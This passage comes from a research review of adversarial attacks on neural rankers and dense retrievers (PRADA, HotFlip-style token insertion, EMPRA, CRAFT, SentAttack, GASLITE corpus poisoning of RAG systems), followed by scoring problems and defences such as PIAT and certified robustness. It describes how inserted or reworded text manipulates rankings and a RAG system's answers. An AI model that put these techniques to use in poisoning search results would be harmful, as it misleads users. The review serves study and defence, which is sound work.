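Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. When they picked the words to replace at random instead of using the surrogate, the success rate on full documents fell from 96.7% to 86.1%. When they still used the surrogate to pick the words but used chance to guide the choice among synonyms, it fell only to 94.7%. It fell furthest, to 39.6%, when they dropped both the synonym step and the check against the target's own ranking, so that the attack replaced every selected word with the output of the surrogate's calculation.

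The attack thus gained more from testing changes against the target's ranking than from the copied ranker. A white-box test in the longer version that Wu and colleagues published in 2023 supports this. Giving the attack the target's real parameters raised its success rate from 96.7% to 96.8% on full documents and from 91.4% to 94.4% on passages. Keeping a ranker's parameters secret offered very little protection as long as the attacker could see how each edit changed the ranking.

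On a public search engine, the hard part is seeing the effect of each change. The attacker would have to publish each version of the page and wait for the engine to index it, up to 50 times for one document. That could take months, even though it is far fewer tries than the attack by Raval and Verma could need. Wu and colleagues left an attack on a live engine to future work.

The 2023 version also tested the attack on two older neural rankers, with BERT still as the surrogate. The attack succeeded on 96.1% of full documents under Conv-KNRM and 95.7% under Duet, compared with 96.7% under BERT. A surrogate therefore does not need the same design as its target, and the results give no reason to think BERT was easier or harder to attack than the older rankers. The attack was not tested on BM25, so the comparison with keyword methods remained open.

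The success rate was lowest, at 84.5%, for documents that started in positions 11 to 20, which have strong competitors just above them. It dropped again, to 87.5%, for documents that started in the last ten positions. Wu and colleagues suggest that these were too far from the query's topic for synonyms to help.

### Readers and spam filters

Three people read 360 original documents, 360 altered by PRADA and 360 altered by repeating words, all mixed together. They judged 88% of the originals, 85% of the PRADA versions and 6% of the repeated-word versions to be unaltered. Their average grammar ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.50, 3.23 and 1.69 respectively. Agreement among the three was moderate for PRADA, with κ between 0.41 and 0.49.

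PRADA did less well on meaning. The readers compared each altered document with its original and gave 2 for full consistency, 1 if they could still understand the original information and 0 if the two were unrelated. PRADA averaged 1.37, so at least 31% of the ratings were below 2, or 63% if nobody gave a 0. The similarity program had scored PRADA's documents at about 95%, so it missed changes that readers noticed. Some of these were probably grammatical slips, such as "it awards the vote" becoming "he awards the vote" in the page on Japan.

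The readers' ratings weaken the claim that PRADA preserves meaning, but they do less to weaken the claim that the ranker made mistakes. Rewording a page in slightly worse English, with almost the same meaning, seldom makes it a better answer. Synonym attacks therefore usually leave less doubt about what the ranker should have done than the random word changes in the 2021 study.

Wu and colleagues also ran a spam detector on the altered documents. At its strictest setting, it flagged 99.4% of the documents with repeated words and 19.2% of those altered by PRADA. At its most lenient, it flagged 81.0% and 7.1%. The difference is unsurprising because the detector looks for term spam and PRADA adds no blocks of query words. Wu and colleagues give no detection rate for unaltered documents. If the detector also flagged 15% of those at its strictest setting, for example, it could barely recognise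 PRADA's edits.

### Words that move documents for almost any query

*BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) measured how far a document moved in the ranking when a few words were added to it. The attackers had full access to the ranker and did not try to keep the text natural. They adapted HotFlip, the gradient method that Ebrahimi and colleagues had used on text classifiers, to search BERT's whole vocabulary for these words, and added at most 20 tokens (words or word fragments).

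Wang and colleagues trained one BERT reranker on ClueWeb09 and one on MS MARCO passages. They attacked a ranked list of 100 documents for each of 200 ClueWeb09 queries and 1,200 MS MARCO queries. For each query, they drew ten documents from the top 50 to demote and ten from the rest to promote. They reported how far documents moved as a share of the farthest they could have moved. A document in position 10 can fall at most 90 places, so a fall to position 82 counts as 72/90, or 0.8.

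Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the attack. One searched for the best words for each document and query, and the other searched for a single set of words that would work for all queries. The table shows the average movement with three added tokens on MS MARCO and five on ClueWeb09.

| Added words | MS MARCO, demotion | MS MARCO, promotion | ClueWeb09, demotion | ClueWeb09, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
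| Chosen for each document | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| The same for all queries | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

On MS MARCO, three well-chosen tokens moved the average passage from the bottom half of the list into the top three, or from the top half into the last few positions. Randomly chosen tokens had a much smaller effect. Five tokens moved the ClueWeb09 documents less far, perhaps because those documents are longer. One token still produced about 46% of the possible movement on ClueWeb09, and seven produced more than 90%.

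Where the words were placed also mattered. Wang and colleagues found that the ranker relied heavily on the beginning of a document, so that part was the most vulnerable. The reranker processes at most 512 tokens, which excludes the end of a long web page. This may also be why replacing a document's first 50 words at random had such a large effect in the PRADA experiments, while replacing its last 50 words raised only 11% of documents.

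Many of the added words recurred across queries. When the attack tried to demote the top-ranked document for each of 40 sampled ClueWeb09 queries, "acceptable" was among the five added tokens for nearly half of them, including queries about dieting, Neil Young and septic system design, which have little to do with the word. Most of the added words that Wang and colleagues found also related to sensitive topics such as ethnic groups, diseases and natural disasters. They see this as a sign of bias in BERT's training text or in the ranking datasets.

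The demotions are some of the clearest evidence of ranker error in this literature. A page on septic systems still answers the question after someone adds five stray words at the top. It may look slightly odd, but no reader would move it from first place to near the bottom of the list. With most other attacks, it is less clear whether the document deserved its new position.

When the attacker picks words for each query, a passage's rise in rank is harder to interpret, because the search covers the whole vocabulary and could select the query's own words. Matching the query cannot explain the results when the attacker uses the same three words for every query, because no three words can match 1,200 different queries. Those words still moved low-ranked passages 89% of the way to the top, so the ranker must have learned to raise scores for reasons unrelated to the query.

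These fixed words resemble the universal perturbation that Li and colleagues found for image search in 2018. An attacker who has such words can add them to another page without further calculation. However, finding them required access to the ranker's parameters, and words that work on one trained model may fail on another. Wang and colleagues also accepted that their altered documents would read less naturally than those from synonym attacks, and relied on adding only a few tokens to keep the change inconspicuous. The study is therefore better evidence of weaknesses in BERT rankers than of the attacks a website owner could carry out undetected.

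### Inserting whole sentences

Later attacks tried to produce large changes in rank while keeping the text readable by adding whole sentences. In 2020, Goren and colleagues had already promoted documents by replacing one passage with another. According to Wu and colleagues, that study used feature-based rankers and relied on human judges to check the quality of the result.

*EMPRA* (2024) describes a black-box attack on neural rankers that generates text and inserts it into the target document. The attack moves the embeddings of the document's sentences towards three anchors: the query, the document that currently ranks first, and the sentence in that document that is most similar to the target. The inserted text should raise the target document's rank while still fitting the surrounding text. Unlike PRADA, the method does not depend on a particular surrogate model.

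On MS MARCO passages, the attack moved almost 96% of target documents from positions 51–100 into the top ten, the part of the list that users read. For a harder group of targets, it moved 65% into the top ten and 87% into the top 50. The first result is a much larger effect than PRADA's 96.7%, because PRADA could count a move from position 60 to 59 as a success.

*EMPRA* presents the inserted text as imperceptible to both human reviewers and automated systems. But the ranker may still be right to promote a page whose inserted text readers can't spot. A sentence modelled on the top document may add a correct answer, in which case the page deserves to rise, or it may only sound like a correct answer. The share of documents that reach the top ten doesn't distinguish between these cases.

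The students in the 2017 competition did something similar by hand when they imitated the previous winner. Using the top document as an anchor automates this, and the high success rate suggests that BERT-era rankers are at least as vulnerable to imitation as LambdaMART was. The comparison is rough because the students were competing against one another, while an attacked document competes against documents that don't change.

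*Led to Mislead* (2026) introduces CRAFT, an attack in which a language model writes the adversarial content. One version uses Qwen3, an openly available model. The developers trained the language model by preference optimisation, which compares possible outputs and makes the preferred ones more likely. They tested CRAFT on MS MARCO and on two sets of queries from TREC's Deep Learning track, again with an easy and a hard group of targets.

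The CRAFT paper compared its attack with four older ones, PRADA, EMPRA, IDEM and AttChain. CRAFT was the most successful on the hard targets in all three sets of queries. Among the older attacks, AttChain did best on the hard MS MARCO targets, but EMPRA beat it on both TREC sets. Raval and Verma had seen a similar reversal among rankers when they moved from MS MARCO to WikiQA, so a result on one collection is weak evidence about another.

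CRAFT's altered documents had a similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for EMPRA and AttChain, which also distorted the text more. IDEM distorted the text about as little as CRAFT, because both leave the document's core content alone. The differences in similarity are too small to show much about how well each attack preserved meaning, especially as readers had found changes in PRADA's documents despite a similarity score of 95%.

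PRADA did poorly in this comparison. *Led to Mislead* groups it with AttChain as an attack that relies on heavy insertion and lets the text drift from its original meaning. But PRADA replaces words rather than inserting them, and in its developers' tests it changed only 7.8% of the words in a passage. The criticism about meaning is easier to accept, because readers in those tests rated PRADA 1.37 out of 2 for preserving meaning.

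## How attacks on rankings are scored and why the scores do not compare

PRADA and EMPRA both report a main result of about 96% on MS MARCO. PRADA's figure is the share of documents that rose by at least one place, while EMPRA's is the share that entered the top ten. Researchers also choose different target documents, list lengths and rankers, and any of these choices can change a result as much as switching to another attack.

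### The main measures

Recent attack papers mostly report the same three measures. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023), *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) and *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) all use versions of them:

- The attack success rate is the share of target documents that rank higher after the attack than before.
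- The average boost is the number of places a target document gains, averaged over all targets.
- The top-K rate is the share of target documents that enter the first K positions, often the first ten.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues list a fourth, the normalised ranking shift (NRS):

NRS = (old position − new position) / old position × 100%

Moving a document from position 100 to 50 scores 50%, and so does moving it from 20 to 10, although only the second move brings it into the top ten.

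The four measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose an attacker tries three attacks on each of the 90 documents in positions 11 to 100, targeting one document at a time.

| Attack | Success rate | Average boost | Top-10 rate | Average NRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every document rises one place | 100% | 1.0 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| The last 40 documents rise 49 places each | 44% | 21.8 | 0% | 28% |
| The last ten documents rise to first place | 11% | 10.5 | 11% | 11% |

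The first attack has a perfect success rate, but only one of its 90 documents, which started in position 11, reaches the top ten. The second has the best average boost and NRS, but a user who reads only the first ten results would see none of its documents. The third fails on 80 documents but is the only one of much use to a website owner.

Karmakar and colleagues count any rise in rank as a success, so their figure of up to 91% for one added word doesn't measure how many documents a user would newly see. They also report success separately for each band of ten positions, which shows where in the list a ranker is weakest. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks* targets a group of related queries with each document and counts the document as a success if it rises for at least a% of them. A document that rises for three queries out of five therefore succeeds at a = 50 and fails at a = 75.

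Karmakar and colleagues also report the average gain in the ranker's score, which is hard to interpret without the scores of the competing documents. An edit that adds 0.5 to a document's score raises it about 50 places if neighbouring documents differ by 0.01, but may not move it at all if they differ by 1. The average boost in rank is also hard to interpret without those scores, because the same small gain moves a document many places where scores are close together and few where they are far apart.

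Attacks on first-stage retrievers use yet another meaning of success. *Robust Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial, plotted PRADA's 91.4% on passages beside 69.9% for MCARA, an attack on a retriever, and labelled both "success rate". PRADA only had to raise a document that was already in the list. By the tutorial's definition, an attack on a retriever has to bring in a document from outside the list, so MCARA may well be the stronger attack despite its lower percentage.

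### Promotions that leave NDCG and MRR unchanged

Researchers who test defences often compare MRR before and after the attack instead, which can miss a successful promotion.

Suppose a query has one document with a relevance judgement above 0, and the ranker puts it first. An attacker then moves an irrelevant page from position 60 to position 2. NDCG@10 and the reciprocal rank are both 1 before and after the attack, even though the attacker's page is now the second result. They would fall, to 0.63 and 0.50, only if the attacker's page took first place. In general, NDCG doesn't change when an irrelevant document enters the list below the last relevant one, because it displaces only other irrelevant documents.

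The measures also can't fall if they start at zero. In the 2021 comparison of eleven rankers, the BERT reranker placed no relevant document in the top ten for 43% of MS MARCO queries. On those queries, an attacker could fill all ten positions without lowering NDCG@10.

The score also depends on how many documents the attacker alters. One promoted document can push a relevant document down by only one place, so it can at most halve the reciprocal rank, from 1 to 1/2. Ten promoted documents can push the relevant one from first place to eleventh, which cuts MRR over the first ten positions from 1 to 0. The tutorial's definition of robustness adds all the adversarial documents to the test set at once. An MRR under attack therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many documents per query the attacker changed.

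Researchers on classifiers have had a milder version of this problem. *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (2022) uses ranking measures to evaluate attacks on classifiers, which also sort their possible labels by score. Suppose the correct label is "cat". If an attack swaps it with "dog" at the top, its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 1/2. If the attack pushes it down to tenth, its reciprocal rank falls to 1/10. Accuracy counts each attack as one mistake, so it doesn't distinguish them, but it does register both, whereas NDCG may not register an attack on a search result.

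### Relevance labels after an edit

All measures of list quality depend on relevance judgements, and those judgements describe the documents as they were before the attack. In the rice example, NDCG fell from 0.70 to 0.58 when E rose to second place, but that calculation kept E's old judgement of 0. Suppose the phrases that E's author added correctly explain how long cooked rice keeps, and an assessor would now give the page a 2. The attacked list then has an NDCG of 0.73, while leaving E in last place would give 0.71. The ranker was right to promote the page, but an attack paper would count the promotion as a success for the attacker.

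MS MARCO's relevance labels are doubtful even before an attack edits the text. The collection has only about one passage judged relevant per query, and evaluators normally treat every unjudged passage as irrelevant, so some of the target documents in these experiments probably already answered the query. The query sets from TREC's Deep Learning track have far more judgements per query, but they contain only 43 queries for 2019 and 54 for 2020, and their judgements were also made on the unaltered text.

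The success rate, average boost and top-K rate don't need judgements at all, which may be one reason they are popular. They simply assume that the document should have stayed where it was. To support that assumption, researchers check whether the edited text still looks natural and keeps its meaning. According to Liu and colleagues, the usual checks are a detector for term spam, online grammar checkers such as Grammarly, human readers, and perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

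perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)), summed over the n words of the text

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity is 50. Fluent text has low perplexity, and a string of unrelated words has very high perplexity. However, "eat cooked rice within four days" and "eat cooked rice within nine days" are about equally fluent, and a grammar checker would accept both.

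Human readers could judge whether an altered document is relevant to the query, but researchers usually ask them to rate other qualities. The survey lists these as imperceptibility, fluency and similarity of meaning. Similarity comes closest to relevance, but adding one sentence to a long page can supply a missing answer while leaving the page's meaning almost unchanged. Readers also disagree a good deal, and their agreement on PRADA's documents was only moderate.

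Some recent work uses a language model instead of human readers. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 32 altered documents per attack on a scale from 1 to 5. SentAttack averaged 3.77 and MCARA 3.81, a difference that totals just over one point across the 32 documents.

SentAttack also shows how serious the labelling problem can be. The attack groups the documents that the search system returns for a query by similarity and attaches a representative document from one group to the target document. It then swaps words for synonyms to raise the target's score further. If the attached document answers the query, so does the combined document, unless the synonyms spoil the answer. Attaching a document without changing any words moved 27.4% of the easiest targets into the top ten, compared with 55.4% for the full attack. Some of those promotions were probably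 correct, but the results do not distinguish them from the mistakes.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, avoid most of this difficulty. Their attack, GASLITE, inserts new passages into the collection instead of editing existing ones. Each passage begins with a fixed statement the attacker wants people to see, such as a toxic remark or a negative comment about Harry Potter, followed by 100 tokens chosen using the retriever's gradients. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted single queries, the statement alone never reached the top ten. A toxic remark followed by jumbled words answers almost nobody's question, so a retriever that ranks it first has clearly made a mistake. The drawback is that a reader would often notice such a passage, whereas PRADA's documents looked largely normal.

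### List depth and starting position

Wei and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for assuming candidate lists of 1,000 documents. Their concern is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents a retriever has found. These systems typically give the model only five to ten documents, so raising a document to position 800 would achieve nothing.

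Their experiments show how much the scores depend on this choice. They attacked one retriever on 300 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, with 30 targets per query, and grouped the targets by starting position. The table shows the share of targets that the full attack brought into the first 10, 100 or 1,000 results.

| Targets | Documents, start | Top 10 | Top 100 | Passages, start | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
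|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 101–200 | 55.4% | 93.7% | 1,000–2,000 | 50.6% | 92.8% |
| Middle | 201–1,000 | 51.9% | 84.1% | 2,000–10,000 | 45.9% | 83.2% |
| Hard | beyond 1,000 | 34.9% | 57.5% | beyond 10,000 | 31.2% | 54.9% |

Moving to the deeper cut-off adds 22 to 42 percentage points. For passages, Wei and colleagues report only the top 100 and top 1,000, even though they argue that a realistic cut-off is between five and ten. Their passage results therefore don't show how often the attack would matter in the systems they describe.

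The cut-off can also change which attack looks better. On the easy passages, PRADA brought 28.4% of targets into the top 100 and MCARA brought 20.1%. For the top 1,000, the figures were 68.2% for PRADA and 83.1% for MCARA. Wei and colleagues had to adapt PRADA, which was designed for rerankers, so neither comparison is quite fair to it.

The meaning of "easy" also varies. Easy targets start in positions 101–200 in one half of this table and 1,000–2,000 in the other. EMPRA's success rate of almost 96% was for targets in positions 51–100.

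How much an attacker may change a document is just as important. SentAttack accepts a synonym only if its similarity to the original word meets a threshold. Raising this threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut the share of mixed passage targets that entered the top 1,000 from 64.7% to 38.4%. An ε of 8/255 means the same thing in every test on CIFAR-10, but the meaning of a 0.80 similarity depends on the program that computes it. SentAttack also applies its threshold to single words, while PRADA limits the similarity of whole documents.

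Most of the documents that the attack got past the retriever ranked low in the next stage. Wei and colleagues passed the retriever's results to a neural reranker, which produced lists of 100 documents. Easy targets had an average position of 63.5, and 13.5% of them reached the top ten. A random order would give an average of 50.5 and put 10% in the top ten. Hard targets had an average position of 89.7, and 4.9% reached the top ten. If these percentages cover only documents that passed the retriever, fewer than 3% of all hard targets ended up in the final top ten. These results only weakly support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the attack remains effective against the reranker.

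Some individual figures in the paper are also doubtful. The paper sets the NRS to 0 for any document that fails to enter the list, and no document can have an NRS of 100% or more, so the average NRS must be lower than the share of documents that entered. In three cases it is higher. For keyword stuffing on the middle group of documents, for example, 58.0% entered the top 100 but the average NRS was 60.3%. SentAttack's top-10 rate on a random mixture of the document targets was 36.1%, barely above the hard group's 34.9%, although its top-100 rate on the same mixture was close to the average of the three groups. The large effect of list depth is consistent across the table and is probably real despite these errors, but small differences between attacks may not be.

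### The choice of retriever

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers and found that Contriever, one of the most popular test subjects, was unusually vulnerable to attack. They measured success as appeared@k, the share of queries for which at least one inserted passage appears in the first k results. Average boost and NRS do not apply here because an inserted passage has no earlier position.

The table shows five of the nine retrievers in the simplest setting, where the attacker inserts one passage for each of about 50 known queries. Stuffing fills the end of the passage with the query, and Cor.Pois. is an earlier gradient attack based on HotFlip.

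| Retriever | Stuffing, top 10 | Stuffing, first place | Cor.Pois., top 10 | GASLITE, first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96% | 59% | 49% | 100% |
| Arctic | 90% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| E5 | 59% | 27% | 35% | 100% |
| MiniLM | 33% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| ANCE | 31% | 6% | 100% | 100% |

Repeating the query almost always works against Contriever but works only about a third of the time against MiniLM and ANCE, so testing Contriever alone would make the attack look more reliable than it is. Arctic is nearly as vulnerable as Contriever when the goal is to reach the top ten, and considerably more vulnerable when the goal is first place.

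The older gradient attack, Cor.Pois., gives almost the opposite order: MiniLM and ANCE fail on every query, and Contriever fails on only half. Part of the reason is that Cor.Pois. chooses tokens, but an attacker publishes text, which the retriever may divide into different tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif insert the text itself, and GASLITE discards any candidate whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back. An experiment that fed the chosen tokens straight into the retriever would overstate how well Cor.Pois. works in practice.

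Contriever's weakness may come partly from the way it computes its scores. Some retrievers use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which ignores their length. Contriever uses the dot product:

q · p = ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ

Suppose the query's embedding has length 1. An ordinary passage whose embedding also has length 1, with a cosine of 0.9, scores 0.9. An inserted passage that matches poorly, with a cosine of 0.4, scores 1.2 if its embedding has length 3, so it wins under the dot product even though it would lose under cosine similarity. The extra length raises its score for every query with which it has a positive cosine. GASLITE's passages for the dot-product models had unusually long embeddings. This can't be the whole explanation, because ANCE also uses the dot product and resisted stuffing better than any other retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif add that Contriever, unlike Contriever-MS,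 was not trained on MS MARCO. Stuffing reached the top ten on 59% of queries with Contriever-MS. They present these factors as correlations and leave the causes to later work.

The choice of queries affects the score even more than the choice of retriever. When the attacker knew the queries in advance, GASLITE took first place for every query on all nine retrievers, so this setting can't distinguish a strong retriever from a weak one. The attacker also inserted ten passages aimed at a concept such as Harry Potter and tested them on related queries that the attack had not seen. For six of the nine retrievers, an inserted passage reached the top ten for more than half of these queries on average. In the top 100, the figure was close to 100% for all nine, so the differences between them disappeared. When the queries covered every kind of subject, at least one of 100 inserted passages reached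 the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most retrievers.

Inserting more passages also raises appeared@k, even if each passage is no more effective, because only one has to appear. If each passage had an independent 10% chance of appearing, the chance that at least one of ten would appear is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real passages aren't independent, but a result for ten passages still can't be compared directly with a result for one.

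Other studies could copy a check that Ben-Tov and Sharif used to tell whether a low success rate reflects a robust retriever or a weak attack. They calculated the success of a hypothetical attack that could place a passage's embedding exactly at the average of the target queries' embeddings, without having to find text that produces it. GASLITE achieved most of that success on every model in the concept setting. The hypothetical attack's success isn't a true upper limit, because the average is not always the best place for an inserted passage. But the result makes it less likely that the more resistant retrievers look robust only because the attack failed to find good text.

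A high rank is only an intermediate goal if a language model uses the results to write an answer. In a RAG system loaded with the Harry Potter books, GASLITE's passages appeared in the top three results for 65% of 20 questions, and the system's answer turned negative towards Harry Potter for 35%. The attack's success rate is therefore almost twice as high when measured by retrieved passages as when measured by changed answers.

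### Shared benchmarks and software

Classifier researchers have avoided many of these disagreements by sharing their test set-ups. RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, compares defended image classifiers under the same attacks and the same limit on how much an image can be changed. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. The score is accuracy, which rankers don't have, so they can't be entered.

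TextAttack, a software library from the same year, is more adaptable. It builds an attack from a goal, a set of limits, a way to change the text and a search method. The original release had goals for changing a classifier's label or the output of a model that writes text, such as a translator, but none for promoting a document. A tester can write one, but then has to supply the query and candidate list and decide what counts as success.

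BestIR, the collection of datasets that accompanies the survey by Liu and colleagues, covers ranking. According to the survey, twelve of the datasets are for adversarial tests. Researchers built four of those for adversarial work: one holds the documents from the 2017 student competition, two have queries grouped by topic for attacks on several queries at once, and one, DARA, is for testing programs that detect altered documents. The survey's description doesn't specify an attack, a limit on edits or a list of target documents, so two teams could both use BestIR and still differ on nearly everything discussed in this section.

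Adding more files of altered documents would help only partly. Such documents come from an attack on a particular ranker, and another ranker may resist them only because the attack was not designed for it, as with the student texts. RobustBench avoids this problem by running its attacks again on each classifier.

For image rankers, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* proposed something similar in 2021, after finding no existing robustness measure for deep ranking. Its Empirical Robustness Score is the average of a model's results against several simple white-box attacks, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. Averaging can hide a severe vulnerability to one attack. A ranker that scores 100 against four attacks and 0 against a fifth averages 80, which is higher than the average of a ranker that scores 70 against all five. But an attacker who knows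 about the fifth attack would defeat the first ranker every time.

### How much the measurement problem explains

The difficulty of measurement explains the field's slow progress better than it explains its late start. Lam and Riedl measured attacks by their effect on a top-ten list as early as 2004, and the success rate, average boost and top-K rate are simple counts that anyone could have used earlier. Poor evaluation didn't stop research on classifiers either, although most early defences quickly failed.

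Later researchers could expose those failures because they could attack the same classifier on the same images under the same limit. To check a result on rankers, a researcher first has to reconstruct the target documents, the candidate lists and the permitted edits, and even then a different score may come from a difference in set-up. This makes it harder to correct a mistaken claim and less rewarding to try. Nobody has measured how many researchers this has deterred.

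More papers have used the three common measures since 2023, which is an improvement but may overstate how far the field agrees. The topic-oriented and multi-granular attacks both come from the group that wrote the survey. Wei and colleagues, and Ben-Tov and Sharif, work elsewhere and use other measures, partly because they attack retrievers. Agreeing on the remaining choices, especially the target documents and the limit on edits, would probably make results more comparable than adding another measure would.

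## Defences and guarantees for ranked lists, 2022–2026

In 2020 Zhou and colleagues called defence in deep ranking "mostly uncharted". By then, researchers working on classifiers had trained models on attacked inputs, proved that some perturbations could not change a label, and built detectors that reject suspicious inputs. Ranking researchers adapted all three methods between 2022 and 2025. They had to change them because a classifier's defence protects the label of one input, while a document's position also depends on the other documents in the list.

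### Adversarial training and PIAT

Ranking researchers could borrow adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, earlier work in information retrieval often used adversarial methods only to improve ordinary ranking quality. Training against attacks made rankers more robust but usually worse on unaltered lists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce that loss of quality with PIAT, described in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*.

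They began by splitting a ranker's errors into two parts, as earlier work had done for classifiers. The natural ranking error is the share of documents that the ranker puts in the wrong position on an unaltered list. The boundary ranking error is the share that it puts in the right position, but that a permitted edit could lift by at least one place. The robust ranking error is their sum:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

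In the rice example, the correct order is B, C, D, A, E if documents with equal judgements stay in the ranker's order. The ranker puts A first instead of fourth, which pushes B, C and D down one place each. Four of the five documents are in the wrong position, so the natural error is 0.8. Misplacing one document thus causes four errors, whereas a classifier that mislabels one input makes one. If a permitted edit can lift E, the only correctly placed document, the boundary error is 0.2 and the robust error is 1.

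The boundary error is hard to reduce directly, because computing it requires the correct position of every document, which MS MARCO's sparse judgements don't supply. Liu and colleagues therefore use an upper bound:

R_bdy ≤ average over documents d of [ max over permitted edits d′ of 1{position of d′ ≠ position of d} ]

1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The bound holds because any edit that lifts a document from its correct position also changes its position. The right-hand side does not contain the correct position, so the ranker can learn from unjudged documents. The right-hand side is zero if no permitted edit changes the ranking, a property Liu and colleagues call perturbation invariance.

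Training then minimises

L = λ·L_nat + (1 − λ)·L_adv

L_nat is an ordinary ranking loss, which falls as the relevant document's score rises relative to the others. L_adv measures the difference between the ranker's output before and after an attack. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of L_adv. One compares how the scores are distributed over the documents, but it may penalise an attack too lightly if one document moves from last place to first and the others each move down by one. The other two adapt ListNet and ListMLE, existing losses based on the probability of a whole ordering.

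In the ListMLE version, training reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of the original order, calculated from the scores after the attack. Suppose three documents have scores of 4, 2 and 1. If they are drawn one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to score, the probability of drawing them in that order is 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38. If an attack raises the third score to 6, the probability of the original order falls to 4/12 × 2/8 = 0.08, and the loss rises from 0.97 to 2.48.

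Liu and colleagues used PRADA, the synonym attack, to create training attacks on ten documents for each of 100,000 queries. For testing, they used it to attack nine documents in each list for 1,000 other queries. The table shows the results for a BERT reranker.

| Training | MRR@10, unaltered lists | MRR@10, attacked lists | Target documents that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
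| With random synonym changes | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, ListNet version | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE version | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |

The attack cut MRR by 16% for the undefended ranker, 8% after ordinary adversarial training and 4% with the ListNet version of PIAT. Ordinary adversarial training also lowered MRR by 2% on unaltered lists, while PIAT slightly improved it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many unjudged documents PIAT learns from. There was still a trade-off, since raising λ too far improved ranking quality slightly but reduced robustness considerably.

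Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used the same attack to train and test PIAT. They also note that creating the training examples takes a lot of time. More than a third of the target documents still rose in the ranking, although a rise of one place was enough to count.

The study also reports results for BM25 keyword search with no defence, where 56.4% of the altered documents rose and MRR fell by 13%. These results don't settle how keyword search compares with neural ranking, because the edits were designed to fool BERT and an attack aimed at BM25 would probably have done better.

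### The cost of improving both

Larger models and more training data might also avoid the trade-off. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues tested this on first-stage retrievers in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025). They fitted curves to results from models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters and training sets of 30,000 to 480,000 examples. Ranking quality depended more on model size for familiar data and more on the amount of training data for unfamiliar collections. Resistance to attacks followed a regular curve only after adversarial training.

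They estimate that to improve both quality and robustness by 10%, Llama2Vec, a retriever with 7 billion parameters, would need 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. This is a rough extrapolation, because a model of that size would be about 2,000 times as large as the largest one used to fit the curves. To reduce these requirements, they propose adjusting the balance between the two training aims at every step, whereas PIAT keeps λ fixed. They report that this makes scaling as much as 2.5 times as efficient within a certain range.

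A small amount of adversarial training can also leave ranking quality intact but do little to stop attacks. In a preliminary experiment, *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) retrained a retriever with 7,000 generated adversarial documents. NDCG@10 rose by 0.002, and the success rate of attacks aimed at first place fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, which would take a 50% success rate to about 46%.

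### From a guaranteed label to a guaranteed position

Certified defences aim for a mathematical guarantee that covers every edit of a stated kind, including those nobody has tried. The main technique for large neural networks is randomized smoothing. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Make many random copies of the input, for example by adding noise to an image or swapping words for synonyms.
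2. Let the classifier label every copy, and output the label with the most votes.
3. Calculate how far a permitted perturbation could shift the votes. There is a limit, because many of the same random copies could have come from either the original or the altered input.
4. If the winning label would keep its lead even after the largest possible shift, no permitted perturbation can change the output.

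Suppose 80% of the copies of an image get the label "cat" and 15% get "dog", and a perturbation can shift each share by at most 20 percentage points. "Cat" keeps at least 60% and "dog" reaches at most 35%, so the output cannot change. If the limit were 40 points, "dog" could win by 55% to 40%, so there would be no guarantee.

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) extended the guarantee from the most likely label to the k most likely labels. These labels all belong to one image and split the same votes, whereas each document in a ranked list has its own score, so the result is not a guarantee for the top of a ranked list.

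For example, suppose a ranker labels a page relevant if its score is above 0.5, and smoothing guarantees that no permitted edit can raise a particular page's score above 0.45. No permitted edit can then change that page's label from "not relevant". The page also can't enter the top ten if the tenth-ranked page scores 0.60, but it might if the tenth-ranked page scores only 0.40.

### CertDR and synonym changes

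*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CertDR, a method that adapts smoothing to rankers. When CertDR certifies a ranked list, an author cannot move a document from below position K into the top K by replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list, even by replacing every word.

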